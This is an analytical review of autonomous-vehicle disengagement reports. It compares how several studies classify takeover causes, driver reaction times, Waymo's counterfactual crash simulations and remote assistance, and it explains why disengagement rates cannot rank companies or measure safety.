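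Those percentages appear in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study that classified California's reports for 2022 and 2023. The study uses six categories for the automated system, one for outside factors, and 38 narrower "attributes". Unlike the earlier schemes, it separates prediction (forecasting what other road users will do) from planning (deciding what the car should do).

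Going by the published definitions and examples, five typical events would fall into these categories:

| Event | Banerjee and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Boggs and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car misses a vehicle ahead | Perception | Software | Perception | Perception |
| Another driver behaves recklessly | Perception | Emergency | Environment and other road users | Outside factor |
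| Lane markings are faded | Perception | Road surface | Environment and other road users | Perception or localization |
| The car loses track of its position | Computing system | Software | Planning | Localization |
| A software module freezes | Computing system | Software | Hardware and software | System |

Only one of the four schemes has a separate category for failures in which the AV loses track of where it is. Faded lane markings are hard to classify even within a single scheme, because Khan and colleagues list "lane detection issue" under both localization and perception.

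### How one company's wording can decide the result

The 14,778 reports that Khan and colleagues studied contain only 542 distinct descriptions, counting each year separately, because companies often reused the same wording. The researchers read each distinct description, chose a category for it and applied that category to every report with the same text, so one decision about a common description could determine the category of thousands of reports.

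Prediction was the leading cause in the study, at 24% of reports with a known cause. But Apple filed 62% of all reports, and the study attributes a quarter of Apple's 2022 reports and 60% of its 2023 reports to prediction. That comes to roughly 3,400 of the 3,514 prediction cases. For all other companies together, prediction accounts for only about 2%.

One company can still dominate the totals when each distinct description is counted only once. By that count, control was the largest category in 2023, at 28%, largely because Bosch supplied 45% of that year's distinct descriptions and most of Bosch's concerned control. The mix of failures also differs widely between companies. Motional attributed at least 90% of its disengagements to hardware, software or system performance in both years, while control problems made up just over half of Waymo's.

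Apple's wording probably also explains the main finding of Ward (2024), *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*. Ward analyzed the 2023 reports with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and then clustered the descriptions that had a similar mix of topics. The largest of the eight clusters held 3,566 of the 6,584 reports, and 1,926 of those described an incorrect prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Ward took this as a sign that AVs in general need better decision making. But 60% of Apple's 3,194 reports is about 1,916, so the two studies very likely counted the same Apple reports.

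Naming clusters by their common words can also be misleading. Ward called one cluster "Adverse Condition System Failures", and "weather" is among its most frequent words. But a sample description in his paper includes "Non-inclement weather, dry roads", and his program dropped "non-inclement" and kept "weather". If the cluster contains many such entries, its name may be based partly on reports of good weather.

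Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could sort the descriptions. For each description from 2023, they gave Google's Gemini Pro up to 40 similar examples from 2022. The model chose the same category as the human reviewers for 95% of the reports, but for only 74% of the distinct descriptions. The first figure is higher mostly because the model correctly sorted a few phrases that companies repeated many times. The models also tended to confuse planning and prediction with control and other road users. The researchers thought inconsistent human judgments or overlapping categories might be the cause.

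By contrast, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, left out Apple, along with Uber, because both companies had repeated the same text so often. They objected to keyword voting because it could leave many causes unknown, as it did for Tesla. Instead, three student workers marked the words in each description that expressed a cause or an effect, and the researchers trained a language model to do the same. Its best F1 score was 0.90, where 1 would mean it found all the right words and no wrong ones. This score measures agreement with the students, who worked only from the companies' descriptions.

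The researchers also removed descriptions shorter than five words to reduce noise. This rule excludes "Planner not ready" from Volkswagen and "Follower Output Invalid" from Tesla, both of which appear in their sample of the raw data. Short entries like these often come from the software itself, so the filter may have removed a disproportionate number of technical faults.

The tables of causes account for only 9,511 of the 14,282 reports that remained after filtering, perhaps because some early reports did not record who started the disengagement. The largest groups are control (25%), planning (23%) and the test driver (16%). The test driver group includes precautionary takeovers and discomfort. Zhang and colleagues state that errors in perception, localization, planning and control caused more than 75% of disengagements. In their tables, those four add up to 65%, and the total passes 75%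 only if general system faults are included.

The cause also varied with who started the disengagement. Test drivers started 97% of the disengagements that the researchers classified as control failures, whereas planning was the largest category among those the system started. A driver can feel a car brake too late but can't see whether the planner or the controller was responsible. The software can record that its planner timed out but may not record an uncomfortable maneuver. Some of the difference between the two categories may therefore come from what drivers notice and what the software logs.

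### The failures that recur

The table below gives each category's share in the four studies with comparable breakdowns. The shares for Banerjee, Zhang and Khan come from the counts in their tables. For Khan, they differ by about a percentage point from those in the study's summary.

| Cause | Banerjee and colleagues, 2014–16 | Boggs and colleagues, 2014–18 | Zhang and colleagues, 2014–20 | Khan and colleagues, 2022–23 |
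|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 1,431 | 5,731 | 9,511 | 14,617 |
| Perception | 43% | 21% | 14% | 17% |
| Localization and maps | not separate | not separate | 3% | 9% |
| Prediction | not separate | not separate | not separate | 24% |
| Planning | 22%, with control | 35% | 23% | 20% |
| Control | with planning | 7% | 25% | 12% |
| Hardware and software | 33% | 26% | 10% | 17% |
| Environment and other road users | mostly under perception | 12% | 6% | 1% |
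| Test driver | no category | no category | 16% | no category |

Perception errors, poor decisions about how to move, and ordinary hardware and software faults each make up at least a tenth of the cases in all four studies. Their ranking differs between studies, though, and three of the studies use some of the same early reports. The share of cases attributed to perception errors fell from 43% to 17%, but the companies and definitions changed along with the technology, so the fall is not good evidence that perception improved.

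Fu and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Khan and colleagues, examined more than 2,500 disengagement reports from 2021. They attributed 14% of the disengagements to faults in hardware, software or other systems and 69% to "insufficiencies", meaning the system worked as built but was not good enough for the situation. By this account, most of the disengagements that other researchers assign to a "failed" component did not involve a breakdown.

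### Disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou

Data from outside California give another view of takeovers that had little to do with how the car chose to drive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, examined 2,843 disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They wanted to improve a driving policy, the part of the software that chooses the car's actions, by retraining it on situations it had handled badly. To do that they had to discard takeovers that were not the policy's fault. They describe four classes:

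- a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road
- another vehicle overtakes across a double yellow line and cuts in front of the AV
- the driver takes over casually, without any failure by the policy
- the driver takes over because of a failure elsewhere, such as an obstacle that the perception system missed

The paper does not give the number of cases in each class, so it can't show how common casual takeovers are.

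The researchers' method finds the reason for a takeover by checking whether a road user did something the policy had not met in training. A model based on the policy's past driving generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position had a probability below 0.01%, the method marks that moment as the start of the reason for the takeover. If no road user did anything that unusual beforehand, the method classes the takeover as casual and excludes it from retraining.

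Zhou and colleagues tested this sorting on 2,400 frames of normal driving, which they treated as casual takeovers in place of real ones. The method correctly detected no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of the frames, and in 99.7% when it ignored road users more than 20 meters away. To test failures outside the policy, they put garbage in the path of a simulated car and had a simulated driver stop for it. The method detected no policy fault in 94.7% of 600 such frames.

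These tests show that the method seldom raises a false alarm when the surrounding traffic behaves normally, but not that it can recognize a real takeover that involved no policy failure. If the policy mishandles a familiar situation, such as an ordinary left turn, while other road users behave normally, the method would probably call the takeover casual. It also can't distinguish a casual takeover from a perception failure, since it gives the same result for both.

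### Why a description is not a root cause

When Zhou and colleagues started the simulated retraining at the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved. When they started it at an earlier moment picked out by their method, the policy got through 82% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases without a collision or getting stuck, compared with 55% for a policy trained on direct replays of the recordings. The mistake that leads to a takeover has usually happened before the driver takes over, so a short description of the takeover may leave it out.

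Khan and colleagues found that test drivers wrote the descriptions in response to company prompts, which varied widely in detail and changed between 2022 and 2023. The researchers often had to infer what other road users had been doing, and they warn that their attributes generally describe shortcomings in how the system performed, not root causes. Ward cites an earlier attempt to turn the reports into simulated test scenarios, in which many entries also held too little information to reconstruct the event.

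Explanations of the same event can differ widely, as a collision in Mountain View shows. According to Banerjee and colleagues, a Waymo prototype decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car behind hit the AV. The researchers give the log entry as either "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user", which places the problem outside the car, or "incorrect behavior prediction", which places it in the software. They concluded that the perception system was too slow to work out how the scene was changing, which led the car to make a poor decision.

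Even a correct description of the part that misbehaved may not identify what needs repair. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 software bugs in seven robotics systems, in which failures often involved several communicating components although the repair was confined to a single file. Causes can also lie outside the software. *Automated vehicles' safety* (Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi, 2025) found that disengagements in California also reflect human perceptions, road conditions and the testing companies' characteristics.

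To trace a symptom to its cause, engineers need recordings of what the sensors captured, what the software inferred and which commands it sent. Companies have such recordings, and outside investigators have obtained some after serious crashes, but California's disengagement reports never included them.

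## Takeover records: how drivers responded and what would have happened otherwise

In California's early reports, some companies recorded how long the test driver took to regain control after a fault. This time is relevant to resilience because the driver is usually the last safeguard during supervised testing.

### From alert to control

The DMV defined reaction time as the time from when the system alerted the test driver to a technology failure to when the driver took manual control. Banerjee and colleagues found an average of 0.85 seconds. In that time a car travels 31 feet at 25 miles per hour and 81 feet at 65.

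Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, had found almost the same average in the first year's reports. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's averaged 0.84 seconds over 487. The two studies used overlapping reports, and most of the precise data came from Google and Mercedes-Benz. Other companies gave only limits such as "less than 1 second", which Dixit and colleagues left out. Banerjee and colleagues used the top of any range, which can only have raised their average.

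A few drivers who took much longer than the rest raised the average reaction times. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, and since reaction times can't be below zero, a spread that wide requires some very slow responses. On city streets, the most common time at the two companies was about 0.37 seconds, less than half the mean.

The longest entry, from Volkswagen, is nearly four hours. Banerjee and colleagues suspected a measurement error but could not confirm it. Their average can't be an ordinary mean that includes this entry, because the entry would add more than 2.5 seconds even if spread over all 5,328 disengagements in the study.

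For comparison with ordinary driving, both studies cite a 1997 report by Fambro and colleagues on stopping distances, which found a braking reaction time of 0.82 seconds in test vehicles and about 0.27 seconds more when people drove their own cars. Banerjee and colleagues added the two to get 1.09 seconds for an ordinary driver, and concluded that people supervising an AV need to be as alert as people driving. That may well be true, but the AV test drivers' reaction times don't establish it, because how fast they had to respond depends on how much time the fault left them. The times may also not be directly comparable, because braking studies normally start timing when a hazard appears, and so include the time needed to notice it, while California's times were measured from the alert.

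Many faults trigger no alert. If the perception system misses a stopped truck, the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing. Banerjee and colleagues call the sum of detection time and reaction time the "action window". If noticing takes one second and reacting takes 0.85, a car at 65 miles per hour covers 176 feet before the driver has control, more than twice the distance it covers during the reaction alone. Drivers started about half of the disengagements at both Waymo and Mercedes-Benz in this period, usually without an alert. The reports did not give detection times, and by 2024 the California Code of Regulations did not require them to include reaction times either.

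### Whether drivers grew less alert

Banerjee and colleagues also concluded that test drivers became less alert as the miles accumulated. Reaction times rose with cumulative miles, with a correlation of 0.19 at Waymo and 0.11 at Mercedes-Benz. A straight-line relationship with miles therefore accounts for about 4% and 1% of the variation in reaction times (the square of each correlation). For the first year alone, Dixit and colleagues found correlations of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, or about 3% and 1.5% of the variation.

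These correlations are statistically significant, but the effect is small. The first-year correlations and standard deviations suggest that, at each company, an increase of one standard deviation in cumulative miles was associated with reactions about a tenth of a second slower. A car going 25 miles per hour travels less than four feet in that time.

The mileage is also a total for the whole company, so someone who joined Waymo's test team in November 2016 was credited with a million miles on the first day. Slightly slower reactions could therefore come from new staff, different routes or less urgent alerts as easily as from drivers losing concentration. Dixit and colleagues attribute the slowing to growing trust in the automation, but neither study measured trust or followed individual drivers.

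The researchers offer a second piece of evidence that trust affects manual takeovers. In months with more automatic disengagements per mile, drivers also took over manually more often per mile (a correlation of 0.73). They explain this as drivers losing confidence after seeing the system fail. But immature software or difficult roads would also raise both rates. The correlation also covers only two companies, and Mercedes-Benz's overall disengagement rate was several hundred times Google's. That difference could produce much of the correlation even if no driver changed behavior.

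Reaction time is a poor test of alertness because a driver who has stopped watching the road, like the one in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, may still respond quickly to an alarm. Inattention would mainly increase the time drivers take to notice faults that trigger no alarm, and the companies did not report that time.

### Takeovers without an alert

Recordings from ordinary cars show more of what happens during a takeover. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, each covering the ten seconds before and after the automation disengaged. The cars had Level 2 driver assistance and were not AVs. The manufacturer's own system was in control in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot, an open-source system, was in control in the rest.

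The researchers excluded takeovers that drivers made in order to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is partly because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off. As a result, many of these takeovers have no alert from which to measure a reaction time.

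Takeover records also show that the danger often continues after the driver has control. Wang and Zhou measured time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 60-foot gap closing at 20 feet per second gives a time-to-collision of three seconds. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged, and in 78.5% of them time-to-collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

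Braking doesn't raise time-to-collision at once, because the gap keeps shrinking until the two speeds match. If *s* is the gap and *c* the closing speed, time-to-collision starts to rise only when the car behind is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than

*c*² / *s*

In the example this is 400/60, or 6.7 feet per second per second, which takes moderate braking. If a driver takes over but brakes more gently than that, the time left before a collision is still shrinking.

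The researchers selected cases in which the gap was already closing, so the lowest value would often come shortly after the takeover whatever the driver did. The 78.5% figure therefore doesn't show that taking over made matters worse. The study does show that California's timing stopped too early to tell whether a recovery had succeeded, because the conflict in these cases took a median of about two seconds after disengagement to resolve.

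Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied safety drivers who supervised another human rather than an automated system. Trainees at Vay, a remote-driving company where Hans works, drove cars around Las Vegas from a control station with screens, a steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver sat in the car. Over 14,292 kilometers (8,880 miles), the safety drivers intervened 183 times because of mistakes by the 25 trainees. This count excludes interventions due to technical failures or other road users' misbehavior.

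The largest group of interventions (38%) involved trainees who did not respond properly to other road users or obstacles. Another 22% involved drifting out of the lane, and 19% involved braking too late for a stop sign or traffic light. Trainees with less than 200 kilometers of experience accounted for 27 of the 35 late-braking cases. In 25 of those 27, they noticed the sign or light in time and called it out, but did not brake hard or early enough.

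Interventions fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 kilometers and then leveled off. For the three largest groups of mistakes combined, the published percentages work out to one intervention every 23 miles during the first 200 kilometers and one every 180 miles after that. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, but only 16 of the 25 trainees contributed data beyond 500 kilometers, and the safety drivers may have waited longer to intervene as they came to trust a trainee. Hans and Adamy acknowledge they don't know whether the mistakes would have become dangerous without the interventions.

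### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Companies try to determine what would have happened without a takeover by using counterfactual simulation, which replays the event as if the driver had not intervened. According to Dixit and colleagues, Google simulated the 69 manual disengagements in its first California report and found that 13 would have ended in a collision.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method in more detail. The researchers, all at Waymo, studied 6.1 million miles driven in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators on board, and 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. For each disengagement, the simulation works as follows:

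1. It starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the operator took over, and runs the software version that was in the car that day on the recorded sensor data. This gives the path the car would have taken.
2. It compares that path with the recorded movements of everyone else nearby. If the paths never overlap, it counts no contact.
3. If they do overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
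4. If the two still touch, it estimates the severity from the impact speed, the angle and the object struck.

Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode as a disengagement, and more than 99.9% of these led to no simulated contact. Of the 69 takeovers Google had reported earlier, 13 led to simulated contact, but Google had reported only those it judged necessary for safety, a judgment California left to the companies. The two rates therefore have different denominators. The percentage from Schwall and colleagues implies at least 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles.

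The study reports 47 contacts, including very light ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the stopped AV | 1 | 2 |
| Another vehicle reversing into the AV | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
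| Total | 18 | 29 |

The cars had 20 actual contacts in all, but two are listed as simulated because the replay produced a worse outcome than the real event. One of the 20 happened in driverless operation, which leaves 19 with an operator on board. Waymo estimates that there would have been 46 without the operators, which means they prevented more than half.

Takeovers also changed which kinds of crash appear in the record. An operator can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a car waiting at a light, and rear-end collisions make up 14 of the 18 actual contacts. But an operator can often brake for a vehicle that pulls out from a side street, so such crashes appear almost entirely in the simulations. The actual collisions alone therefore give a misleading picture of the crashes the same software would have without a supervisor.

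The replays can also reveal a recurring problem. In four cases, the AV was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another car tried to pass on the right. The operator took over each time. In simulation without the takeover, the AV turned and the two cars collided. Schwall and colleagues class these as events involving incautious behavior by others, but four similar cases would also give engineers a reason to check how the software monitors the vehicle's right side.

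None of the 47 contacts was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In eight, five of them simulated, airbags deployed or would have been expected to deploy in at least one vehicle. The researchers say 6.1 million miles is too few to draw conclusions about the rate of severe crashes. Even with none observed, the true rate could be as high as about one every 2 million miles at 95% confidence.

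### How other people behave in the replay

Whether a simulated contact occurs depends on what the other road users would have done. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, an AV with another car behind it starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulation lets the AV keep slowing but replays the recorded movement of the car behind, that car hits the AV. A real driver would probably have braked, so the simulation needs a model of human responses.

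Waymo calibrated its models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, but the models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the replays with different assumptions. The models used in this study were also deterministic, so the same situation always produced the same response. Real drivers vary, and one who glances at a phone may brake a second later than usual. If 100 takeovers each had a 5% chance of ending in contact, about five would end that way, but simulations that always used one typical response could produce no contacts.

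There were so many disengagements that even a small average risk of contact would matter. If the 27,000 or more with no simulated contact had an average contact risk of 0.1%, they would have added about 27 contacts and nearly doubled the simulated total. The average risk may be far lower, since many takeovers probably happened with nobody close by, but the published results don't include it.

Simulations can also count collisions that would not have happened. In the one head-on case, a car approached the AV in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated AV braked to a complete stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have continued on the recorded path without reacting. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision. In another case, a driver cut in front of the AV and braked hard for no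 apparent reason, and the simulated AV touched the car at a relative speed of 1 mile per hour. A slightly different response by either vehicle would have prevented the contact.

Driverless operation provides a check on the simulations because the software continues without an operator. At the combined rate of actual and simulated contacts, Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about 0.5 contacts, and Waymo had one. That is consistent with the simulations, but also with a true rate several times higher or lower.

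### From test drivers to ordinary drivers

Test drivers are selected and trained for an unusual job. Dixit and colleagues report that companies hired people from outside software so that their experience would resemble an average driver's, but trained them to handle hazards, using tools such as a rain simulator. California's 2014 rules, reprinted in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), required companies to match the training to the driver's experience and the maturity of the system.

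Waymo chose operators with good driving records, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. The operators did not have to steer or navigate while the automation was on, so they could give their full attention to the road and the car's behavior. Schwall and colleagues expected them to be better at avoiding collisions than people driving in the usual way, and warned against using their performance to predict how the general population would perform.

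Takeover records from road tests help estimate how much a well-run test program relies on its drivers, and roughly how fast a prepared person can respond to an alarm. They are much less useful for estimating how fast the owner of a Level 3 car would respond, since that person may have been watching a film when the system asks for help. Wang and Zhou cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when the situation was not urgent. People presumably respond faster in an emergency, but the range shows how much warning some may need. At 40 miles per hour, the top speed of the Mercedes-Benz system permitted in California, a car travels 111 feet in 1.9 seconds and more than a quarter of a mile in 25.7.

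## Why disengagement rates cannot rank companies or measure safety

A company's disengagement rate depends on its software, where its cars drive, how readily its test drivers take over and what it chooses to report, and the published figures don't separate these influences. When California published the disengagement reports for 2016, several outlets still used them to calculate and compare the companies' rates. Templeton (2017), in *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports*, called Google "so far ahead it's ridiculous", then listed reasons why the numbers were hard to compare.

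### What the rate leaves out or lumps together

The number of disengagements a company reports could depend heavily on which takeovers it judges necessary for safety. Schwall and colleagues counted every switch out of automated mode. By their figures, Waymo's cars around Phoenix had at least one every 226 miles in 2019. In California the year before, Waymo reported one disengagement every 11,017 miles, about a fiftieth of that rate. The roads and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from takeovers that Waymo did not consider necessary for safety.

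The written descriptions seldom let a reader correct for this. According to the law firm Fenwick's article *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), Toyota Research Institute described almost all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", while Pony.ai gave details for each of its own. Templeton objected that Cruise listed mostly planned disengagements and left out the unplanned ones, because he thought only unplanned ones belonged in the reports.

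The choice of roads can affect a company's disengagement rate as much as the quality of its software. Suppose two companies use the same software, which averages one disengagement every 1,000 miles downtown and one every 10,000 miles on freeways. The company that does 90% of its driving on freeways would report one disengagement every 5,263 miles, while the one that does 90% downtown would report one every 1,099. Fenwick describes an industry complaint that miles in dry, thinly populated areas with few intersections are not comparable with miles in San Francisco or Pittsburgh.

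A company may also do most of its driving where California's rule does not apply. Waymo's test cars covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, more than twice what the company reported in California over two years. Templeton noted that other companies did most of their testing on private tracks, and that Tesla reported no miles for 2015 because its Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. Fenwick quotes the reporter Jack Stewart, who imagined a company that tests its newest and buggiest software near its California headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona. That company's California disengagement rate would be a poor measure of its commercial service.

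Disengagement rates also count precautionary takeovers the same as narrow escapes. In Google's rate, each of the 56 early takeovers that the company's simulations classed as harmless counted as much as each of the 13 that prevented a collision. Templeton explained that companies typically tell test drivers to take over if they have any doubts, and that the threshold for doubt varies by driver and company.

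Disengagement reports omit failures that neither the test driver nor the software notices. If a car runs a red light at an empty intersection while the driver is looking elsewhere, there may be no disengagement to report. Better fault detection can therefore raise a company's disengagement rate while making its cars safer. For example, if engineers add a check for a frozen camera, the software will hand over control in situations where it used to keep driving on stale images.

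### Two fleets with the same software

Suppose fleets A and B each drive 100,000 miles on the same roads with the same software. In each fleet, the software behaves questionably 1,010 times. If the driver did not intervene, the car would crash on 10 of those occasions and nothing would happen on the other 1,000.

Fleet A tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so on 191 of the harmless occasions and nine of the dangerous ones. Fleet B tells its drivers to wait until a collision looks likely, which they judge well. They take over on only 11 of the harmless occasions but still on nine of the dangerous ones. Each fleet has one crash, but A reports 200 disengagements and B reports 20.

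Fleet C runs the same software on the same roads, but its operator tells drivers to give the software every chance to recover. They take over on three harmless occasions and seven dangerous ones. On the other three dangerous occasions, the car crashes before they take control. Fleet C reports half as many disengagements as fleet B but has three times as many crashes.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
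|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers on harmless occasions | 191 | 11 | 3 |
| Takeovers on dangerous occasions | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Reported disengagements | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Crashes per disengagement | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Banerjee and colleagues also used accidents per disengagement. This measure is misleading here too, because it makes fleet B look ten times worse than fleet A, although the two are equally safe.

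The general relationship is simple. Let *b* be the number of harmless occasions per mile and *d* the number of dangerous ones. Let *t* be the share of harmless occasions on which the driver takes over, and *c* the share of dangerous ones that the driver catches. Then

disengagement rate = *tb* + *cd*

crash rate = (1 − *c*)*d*

The software and the roads determine *b* and *d*, while the instructions and the drivers' skill determine *t* and *c*. A change in *t* alters the disengagement rate but not the crash rate, as with A and B. When *c* falls, each lost disengagement becomes a crash, as happened to C.

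If all three companies removed their drivers, *c* would be zero and each fleet would crash 10 times per 100,000 miles. A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless testing would want that figure, but could not work it out from the companies' 200, 20 or 10 disengagements. Templeton suggested that every company report the incidents that would have caused accidents, which would mean estimating *d*. He recognized that this takes a good simulator, and that a law could hardly require every company to have one.

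### Four mismatches between evidence and claim

The three fleets drive the same miles on the same roads, so neither better mileage data nor better road data would make their disengagement rates comparable. In the September 2026 position paper *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues call this kind of problem a construct mismatch, meaning that the event a company counts (a takeover) differs from the capability people want to judge (driving safely). A low count is evidence of safety only if somebody has established how takeovers relate to safe driving.

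Their second mismatch is in exposure, the opportunity for an event to happen. A fleet that drives more will have more events, so event counts should be divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. California's disengagement reports were more useful for this than the federal crash reports because companies had to report their test miles. But a mileage total doesn't distinguish city miles from freeway miles.

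A domain mismatch occurs when someone applies a result to conditions in which the cars didn't drive. A low rate on sunny suburban streets is weak evidence of how the cars would perform in snow. The fourth problem is capture, since the data depend on who logs events, how they define them and what they leave out. Lin and colleagues add a problem of governance, because the operator has the fullest records and an interest in the result. They ask for openness about methods and for independent replication where feasible. They don't dismiss companies' own studies, since a study without the operator's data may be impossible.

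The paper has no new data and estimates no safety rates, but it proposes an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators first state the claim they want to support and then specify the evidence it would need. To show, for example, that company X's software would crash less often than company Y's on San Francisco streets without a driver, an evaluator would need an estimate of what would have happened without each takeover, mileage from the same streets at similar times, a common rule for logging events, and a reviewer who works for neither company. California's reports supplied little of this beyond total mileage.

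When the California DMV announced the last full year of disengagement reports, it wrote that they were meant to "provide insight into the operational activities of each permit holder" and not to compare companies. But it published the reports together each year, with every company's miles and disengagements, so anyone could quickly calculate a ranking.

### Whether the ranking changed what companies did

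Publishing disengagement rates gives companies a reason to lower them without improving their cars. A company could tell its test drivers to take over less often, as fleet C did, or move its testing to easier roads. Fenwick argues that the reporting rule discouraged tests likely to produce many disengagements, even when the tests were safe and useful, because they would make a company look less ready than its competitors.

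There is good evidence that disengagement rates mattered to companies. Fenwick quotes a Waymo tweet complaining that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, and similar objections from two chief executives. A poor rate could also have consequences, as when Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's rate to argue against Uber's robotaxi plans.

Evidence that companies manipulated the rate is much weaker. Fenwick reports that some people in the industry accused competitors of driving easier miles over time to simulate progress, but names neither the accusers nor the accused, so the conduct itself remains conjecture. The article gives no example of a company that told its drivers to delay taking over to lower its rate. The disengagement data can't show whether manipulation occurred, because better software and easier roads both make the rate fall. Settling the question would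 take dated driver instructions, route records or testimony from the people involved.

Companies also had reasons to accept a high disengagement rate. A serious crash would harm a company far more than a low ranking, and engineers can learn from a takeover what to fix. Apple reported a disengagement every 1.1 miles in 2018 and later filed most of the state's reports for 2022 and 2023, so it evidently did little to make its record look good.

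Fenwick also claims that the rule discouraged simulation because low road mileage would make a company look unready. This is harder to accept, since a company can test both on roads and in simulation, and the same article puts Waymo's simulated driving at 20 million miles a day.

### Driverless cars and remote assistance

A driverless test car has nobody on board who can take manual control. California's rule still covered these cars, but one that stops and gets advice from a remote worker has not disengaged, because its automated driving system is still driving. It could get advice several times on every trip without a single disengagement.

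In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff, and their replies describe the process. When a Motional car meets an unfamiliar traffic control in a pickup area, it stops and sends a remote agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car proceeds only if its own sensors indicate that the way is clear. Aurora (2026) wrote that if nobody answers one of its trucks, the truck should make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's agents also answer simple questions, such as whether a car is clean or occupied.

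Most of the companies say their remote staff cannot drive the vehicles. But Tesla's staff can take control at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, but the company wrote in February 2026 that it had used the tool only in training.

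Remote assistance replaces only part of what a test driver does. A test driver watches the road all the time and can step in even when the software doesn't detect its own error. Waymo's remote agents don't monitor its cars and respond only when a car sends a request. If the software misreads a signal and doesn't flag the reading as uncertain, nothing prompts the car to send one. The protection that the drivers in fleets A and B gave on dangerous occasions would then be missing unless the software detected the danger.

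Remote workers' advice can also be wrong. The companies told Markey that their systems would reject unsafe suggestions, but his report cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. An error like this can happen without a disengagement.

Cruise gave the clearest figures on how often cars need help. In November 2023, Teslarati summarized a *New York Times* report that Cruise workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that the figure referred to how often cars started a remote assistance session. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023) reports the company's own figures of one session every four to five miles, with cars receiving assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Assuming an average speed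 of 10 miles per hour, each session would have lasted about 30 to 70 seconds. A Cruise spokesperson added that cars often started sessions before they were certain to need help.

Markey's office reported on March 31, 2026, that none of the seven companies had told him how often its vehicles get assistance. Aurora's letter of February 17 said only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied on March 3 that its figures were confidential and, without a standard definition, could be misleading. Motional disclosed the same day that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Without the number of interactions, those percentages don't show whether its cars need less help overall, because other kinds of requests may have increased.

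Waymo came closer to answering, but it gave no rate. In its letter of February 17, it said that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, and that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the situation itself before an agent answers. It argued that the raw number of requests was "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS". It did disclose that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drives over four million miles a week, figures that Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) repeats.

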